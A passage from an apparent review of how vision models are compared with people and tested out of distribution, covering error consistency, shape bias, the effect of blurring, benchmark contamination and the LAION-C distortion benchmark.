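| ViT-22B (384-pixel version) | 0.26 | 87% | 80% |
| CLIP | 0.28 | 60% | 78% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 99% | 71% |
| CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 0.35 | 91% | 75% |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.37 | 96% | 72% |
| CLIP, images passed through a learned filter | 0.38 | 95% | 73% |

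With blurring, CLIP surpassed Imagen and halved the gap between the previous best model and people. Blurring also raised error consistency and shape bias in almost all the other models that Wolff and colleagues tested, although too much blur lowered error consistency again.

The result in the last row deserves less weight because the researchers fitted that filter to the benchmark's own images and human answers and had no separate images to test it on. They also chose the width of the blur by trying several widths on the benchmark. But Imagen's design had already fixed the size of 64 by 64, which still gave 0.35. Another filter, based on measurements of human vision published in 1979, gave 0.365.

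Those measurements suggest why blurring works. The eye's optics and the first stages of the visual system weaken fine detail, and more so when an image appears only briefly. The experiments showed people sharp images for 200 milliseconds, but less of the detail would have reached the parts of the brain that recognise objects. On this account, CLIP had information that people did not, and part of the gap between models and people comes from what they receive rather than how they process it.

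Blurring also reduced CLIP's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as people's. Wolff and colleagues argue that some loss of accuracy may be necessary for high error consistency, and calculated the best error consistency that any set of answers could achieve at each level of accuracy. This limit peaks at 0.674, at an accuracy of 67%, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%. The peak can exceed the human average of 0.43 because an artificial set of answers can be fitted to all the people at once, while real people differ from one another. No model can therefore achieve the highest possible score on both measures. As models become more accurate than people, a fall in error consistency will be increasingly weak evidence about how they recognise objects, unless researchers choose harder images.

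### What remains of the generative explanation

The blurring study leaves little reason to credit Imagen's human-like errors to its generative training. CLIP scored higher than Imagen when it received images of the same size. Stable Diffusion and Parti, the other generative models that Jaini and colleagues tested, also fit this account. They took images of 512 by 512 and 256 by 256 pixels, so they lost no detail to shrinking, and their error consistency was only 0.26 and 0.23. The evidence is weaker for Jaini and colleagues' own explanation, the noise in training. When they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on noisy images, its shape bias rose from 21% to 78%, but its error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18.

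Stable Diffusion and Parti had shape biases of 93% and 92% without the reduction in resolution, so a small input cannot be the general reason why generative models favour shape. Wolff and colleagues show that a model can reach a human-like shape bias without generative training, but their result does not show whether generative training also produces one.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), who are outside Geirhos's circle, addressed that question more directly in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained eleven versions of one network on the same data, changing only the weight given to the generative and discriminative goals, and compared the versions with people on six tests, including error consistency on distorted images. Shape bias increased with the generative weight, to nearly 70% for the best mixed versions, well above an ordinary ResNet-50. Because the design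 and the data stayed the same, this is better evidence that generative training itself encourages the use of shape than any comparison of Imagen with CLIP.

Their main claim is that people resemble a mixture of the two goals, because a mixed version came closest to people on each of the six tests. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because nine of the eleven versions were mixed. If the winner of each test were random, a mixed version would still win all six about 30% of the time. The purely generative version was also at a disadvantage in any classification test, because it had never learned to assign categories. Stronger evidence is that most of the best versions lay near the middle of the range. The mixed versions had higher error consistency than both extremes but lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion, which had far more training data.

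### How many trials a comparison needs

Many of these comparisons rest on differences of a few hundredths, but error consistency is a noisy measure. In the worked example, the two observers shared 15 errors and scored 0.26. If they had shared 10, the score would have been 0.16, and with 20 it would have been 0.37. A difference of five shared errors in 1,000 images changes the score by about 0.1 because accurate observers make so few errors.

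Klein and colleagues, who include both of Geirhos's co-authors on the original error-consistency paper, measured the noise in the score by resampling. They drew trials at random from the existing data, with repeats, until they had as many as before, and then recalculated the score. They did this thousands of times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. In simulations with a true score of 0.5, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the gap between people and models in the 2021 study. Each distortion level in that study has 160 to 640 images, although averaging over many levels makes the final score steadier than the score for any one level.

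The main finding of 2021, that people's errors are more like other people's than like any model's, still held. The ranking of the models was less certain. No model's confidence interval was separate from its neighbours', although resampling the data preserved the order of about 94% of pairs of models. In Brain-Score's ranking by error consistency, any of the top ten models except the leader could have been second. A difference as small as that between Stable Diffusion (0.26) and CLIP (0.28) therefore means little. The effect of blurring is easier to trust because it is larger and appeared in almost every model.

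For new experiments, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials for each person or model, and a confidence interval with every score. They suggest using images hard enough that observers get about 75% right, and never more than 90%. To compare models of different accuracy, they advise using images that people get right half the time. The score then equals the share of outcomes a model would have to copy from people, whatever the model's accuracy, so being more accurate no longer lowers a model's score in itself.

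## Choosing an out-of-distribution test and reporting the result

In their 2020 paper on shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues addressed which harder images to test models on and called on researchers to make out-of-distribution tests standard practice. They hoped that one test procedure would prove simple and effective enough to replace i.i.d. testing as the usual way to benchmark models.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" sets three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. First, the test images must differ clearly from the training images, though people need not be able to see the difference. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can detect such a shift. Second, the test must have a well-defined intended solution. White noise fails this condition because it is unlike a photograph but has no correct label. Third, most current models should struggle with the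 test, because researchers have limited time and many conceivable tests are uninteresting.

The last condition means tests go out of date. The paper's example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning that was meant to be harder to trick than a Turing test. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers looked more closely and found more shortcuts than its designers had expected.

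### Which tests came from the 2020 call

The paper lists eight encouraging examples of OOD tests. Only one, the cue-conflict images, came from Geirhos's earlier work. The others include ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies each image corruption at five strengths. ObjectNet, which another group published the same year, varies the background, rotation and viewpoint of photographed objects in a controlled way, so researchers can separate the effects. ImageNet-A collects photographs that several leading models got wrong.

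The call therefore came when, as its authors acknowledged, stronger tests were already "beginning to gain traction". Other groups also built many of the later tests. Hendrycks and a larger team released ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys and other renditions. WILDS, a 2021 collection of ten datasets by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, took its shifts from real applications. One of its tasks is to find tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied no training data, so it tests for the kind of failure seen in the pneumonia classifier.

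Language researchers had also begun removing shortcuts from their tests before 2020. BERT, a widely used language model, could beat chance on a dataset of short arguments by detecting the word "not". After researchers removed such giveaways from the dataset, BERT's performance fell to chance. The 2020 paper also recommends an easier check, which is to test a model that cannot use the intended information. If a program can answer questions about a film without access to the film, the questions do not test whether it understood the film.

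### What recent model reports include

Reports on large vision models now routinely give some OOD accuracy. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a family of models that Meta trained on 5.4 billion captioned images, and the table shows results for the largest. The descriptions of four of the test sets follow *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), a paper on adversarial robustness.

| Test set | Content | Classes used | Accuracy |
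|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Ordinary photographs | 1,000 | 85.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected in a very similar way | 1,000 | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | 1,000 | 76.5% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, embroidery, toys and other renditions | 200 | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that earlier models got wrong | 200 | 92.6% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in unusual poses, views and settings | 113 | 88.2% |

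The rows are not directly comparable, since choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000. But people selected the photographs in ImageNet-A because models failed on them, and a score of 92.6% means the dataset no longer meets the condition that current models struggle with it.

Meta's researchers also tuned their training recipe to raise the average over these six sets. They call all six robustness benchmarks, although one is the ordinary ImageNet validation set. For example, adding heavier random cropping, changes of brightness and colour, and mirror images raised the average by 0.7 points and ObjectNet accuracy by 2.4. The team did not train on the test images, but using test scores to choose a recipe makes a high score weaker evidence that the model will handle kinds of images nobody anticipated.

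The choice of classes also affects the result. ObjectNet has 313 classes, but most reports use only the 113 that overlap with ImageNet, which favours models that are good at ImageNet's categories. Meta's model led an older model, InternVL-C, by 7.6 points on those 113 classes and by 11.8 on all 313.

*SigLIP 2* (2025), Google's report on a similar family, compares models on the ImageNet validation set, ImageNet-V2, ReaL and ObjectNet. ReaL only corrects the labels of the original validation images, and ImageNet-V2 was designed to be close to the original, so only ObjectNet tests a substantial shift.

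Neither report's main comparison includes shape bias or error consistency. The ViT-22B paper reported both, but Geirhos co-wrote it. Outside his papers, these measures appear mostly in research on how closely models resemble people, and even there his former colleagues are prominent. Wolff and colleagues, for instance, took all three of their measures from model-vs-human. Developers report OOD accuracy much more widely than they report Geirhos's own measures.

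OOD testing is less routine for models that answer questions about images. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of such models, most benchmarks still use the same kind of data as the training sets, with everyday photographs, short English captions and generic questions. Some newer tests change a detail that should change the answer, such as the colour of an object or a number in a chart. A model that relies on a shortcut will often give the old answer.

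A few benchmarks now publish in-distribution and OOD scores side by side. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o scored 86.7% on in-distribution images, 74.9% on one OOD set and 58.9% on a harder one. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results for newer models on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, including jigsaws and folding tasks:

| Model | In-distribution puzzles | OOD puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 80.6% |
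| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.6% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3% | 48.7% |

These gaps may not measure the effect of unfamiliarity. The models attempted the puzzles without first training on the benchmark's examples, and outsiders do not know what their developers trained them on. A puzzle that is OOD relative to those examples may still be familiar to GPT-6 Astra, and it may also be harder than the others.

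### How a test expires

The same problem affects ImageNet-C. Its blur and noise were new to models trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, but not to models trained on web-scale data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms. They easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather effects and compression artefacts. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore show that a model was trained on these corruptions, rather than that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

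ImageNet-C had started to lose its value as a test even for models trained on smaller datasets. According to Li and colleagues, a 2021 study by Mintun and colleagues found that some alterations to training images improved robustness only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. The networks trained on noise in the 2018 study had improved in the same narrow way.

Two studies by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, including Brendel and Bethge, examined how much of a web-scale model's success comes from exposure to similar images during training. In 2023 they removed the images most similar to common OOD test sets from CLIP's training data and retrained it. Accuracy fell on some of the sets but stayed high overall, so near-copies of the test images were not the main explanation. In 2024 they trained CLIP on natural photographs only, without sketches, paintings or other renditions, and found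 that training examples from the same broad style as the test images explained a significant part of its performance. Together, the studies suggest that a model benefits greatly from having seen sketches but doesn't need to have seen one very close to the test sketch.

An old test can still be useful for other purposes. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses CIFAR-10-C, a 2019 set of small corrupted images, to study large pretrained models such as DINOv3. The researchers keep the large model fixed and train a simple classifier on its responses to clean images, so the corruptions are new to the classifier even if the large model saw similar ones in training.

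Familiar corruptions can still cause errors. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Meta on images edited in nine ordinary ways, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the models' internal representations were generally not robust to these edits, which also reduced accuracy on tasks that used those representations. A developer who expects compressed photographs should test on them, whether or not they are out-of-distribution.

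### LAION-C as a worked example

Li and colleagues proposed LAION-C as a replacement for ImageNet-C, using distortions that are rare even on the web. They presented it at a 2025 workshop on spurious correlation and shortcut learning. They grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad categories, such as bird, fruit and musical instrument, and chose 273 validation photographs for each category. They distorted every photograph in six ways, at five strengths each, which produced about 131,000 images.

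Li and colleagues made three checks of whether there is a clear shift from LAION:

- They searched LAION, as described above. The result is evidence against ImageNet-C, not direct evidence for LAION-C.
- They compared models on 16-category versions of both tests. Scores levelled off on ImageNet-C but varied widely on LAION-C. Difficulty is an imperfect sign of distance, though, because an image can also be hard because the distortion has destroyed most of the information in it.
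- They measured the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of a network's responses to two sets of images and is 0 when these match. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

The evidence supports the claim that LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, but it does not show that the distortions are absent from the web. For instance, a public program for making glitch images inspired the glitch effect.

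To check that the images are solvable, the researchers further trained ViT-H, a large vision transformer, on more than 336,000 other ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. The table shows its accuracy before and after this training, along with the scores of people and of EVA-G, the best overall model in the study.

| Distortion | Best person | Average person | EVA-G | ViT-H before | ViT-H after |
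|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic of small pictures | 58.0% | 50.8% | 48.8% | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Redrawn in short vertical lines | 55.3% | 43.6% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitch: shifted strips and colours | 78.7% | 71.0% | 70.8% | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark | 63.4% | 53.1% | 97.2% | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Covered by geometric shapes | 40.4% | 34.3% | 81.0% | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Covered by stickers from other photographs | 35.7% | 29.1% | 53.4% | 24.6% | 67.4% |

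The gains prove that the distorted images contain enough information for much higher scores, but not that this information comes from the object. Stickers cover about 66% of the object at the lowest strength and about 92% at the highest, so although the label is well defined, too little of the object may be visible to recognise it. Li and colleagues suspect that some models recognise these images from the visible background instead. That makes Stickers a weak test of object recognition, because a model can pass it using the kind of cue that the 2020 paper warned about.

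Models struggled with the test in 2025, when EVA-G averaged 67.5%, GPT-4o 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and a ResNet-50 19.9%. The scores were low partly by design, since the researchers set the highest strengths so that either people or a smaller vision transformer could only guess. Whether current models still struggle is uncertain, because the multimodal models in the study date from 2024 and their scores are weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would perform.

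ImageNet-C is also still useful for comparing models, even though they score highly on it. Among 40 models that scored at least 60% on it, the rank correlation with LAION-C (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, so the two tests put roughly 83% of model pairs in the same order.

### People and models on LAION-C

For the human comparison, 19 students completed 11,400 trials in the laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the earlier experiments, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers concluded that the best models now match or outperform the best people on out-of-distribution images.

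The averages support this, but EVA-G's lead is uneven. It scored below the best person on the mosaic, vertical-line and glitch distortions, but far above on the checkerboard and the two distortions that cover the object. Publishing only the overall averages, 67.5% for EVA-G and 55.2% for people, would hide these differences. The human figure is also an average of the best scores on each distortion, and each participant saw only two of the six.

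Li and colleagues also report that models make different mistakes from people, with error consistency of at most about 0.4. The evidence for this is weaker than for the accuracy result because each participant saw different images. Every image has only one human answer, so nobody can calculate how consistent people are with one another, and 0.4 could be far below the human level or close to it. A large difference in accuracy, as on the checkerboard, also limits how high error consistency can be.

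### Artificial distortions or natural shifts

Artificial distortions let researchers compare the same photograph with and without the distortion, control its strength and choose effects that are unlikely to appear in training data. But few applications involve distortions such as stickers covering a photograph.

In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones, such as photographs from a new source. Training on larger and more varied data helped most with natural shifts. These results may not hold for today's web-scale models, which came later, but LAION-C offers no evidence that they have changed.

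The two kinds of test therefore serve different purposes. A controlled distortion can help reveal which cues a model uses. To find out whether a pneumonia classifier will work in a new hospital, researchers need scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, such as the Indiana scans Zech and colleagues used. This difference is also a reason to doubt that any single procedure will replace i.i.d. testing, which Geirhos and colleagues hoped for in their 2020 paper.

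### Grading images by how hard people find them

The strength settings of different distortions have no common scale, so there is no obvious way to say whether a given blur is as severe as a given loss of contrast. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose using human difficulty as the scale. They took 14 of the 17 image sets in model-vs-human and gave each distortion level a score:

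OOD score = (mean logit for distorted images − mean logit for undistorted images) / standard deviation for undistorted images

The logit of an accuracy *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which stretches differences near 100%. For undistorted images, the mean logit was 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If everyone gets 75% right on a distorted set, its logit is 1.10 and its OOD score is (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7.

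Xu and colleagues used a statistical procedure to sort the scores into four groups: reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People were guessing in the extreme group, so the comparisons with models exclude it. The published model-vs-human scores already leave out levels this hard. The distinction between near-OOD and far-OOD is more useful, because models ranked differently in the two groups.

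Xu and colleagues compared the errors of 31 models with people's, using the agreement among people as a baseline. Convolutional networks matched people more closely than vision transformers did on near-OOD images, but the order reversed on far-OOD images. An average over all OOD levels would have hidden this reversal. Vision-language models such as CLIP did well on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, but no model agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another.

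The explanation for these differences is less clear. Xu and colleagues suggest that language may guide the vision-language models towards human-like confusions. But these models were also trained on far more images than the convolutional networks and most of the transformers, which were trained only on ImageNet. The transformers' poor result on near-OOD images may partly reflect their high accuracy, which limits error consistency.

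Grading by human difficulty also changes what "out-of-distribution" means. A heavily blurred photograph is far-OOD on this scale because people struggle with it, even if a model trained on millions of blurred photographs. The scale makes comparisons with people fairer, but researchers still have to compare the test images with the training data to learn whether a model is generalising to something new. They can do this for models trained on an open collection such as LAION, but not for models whose developers keep their data private.
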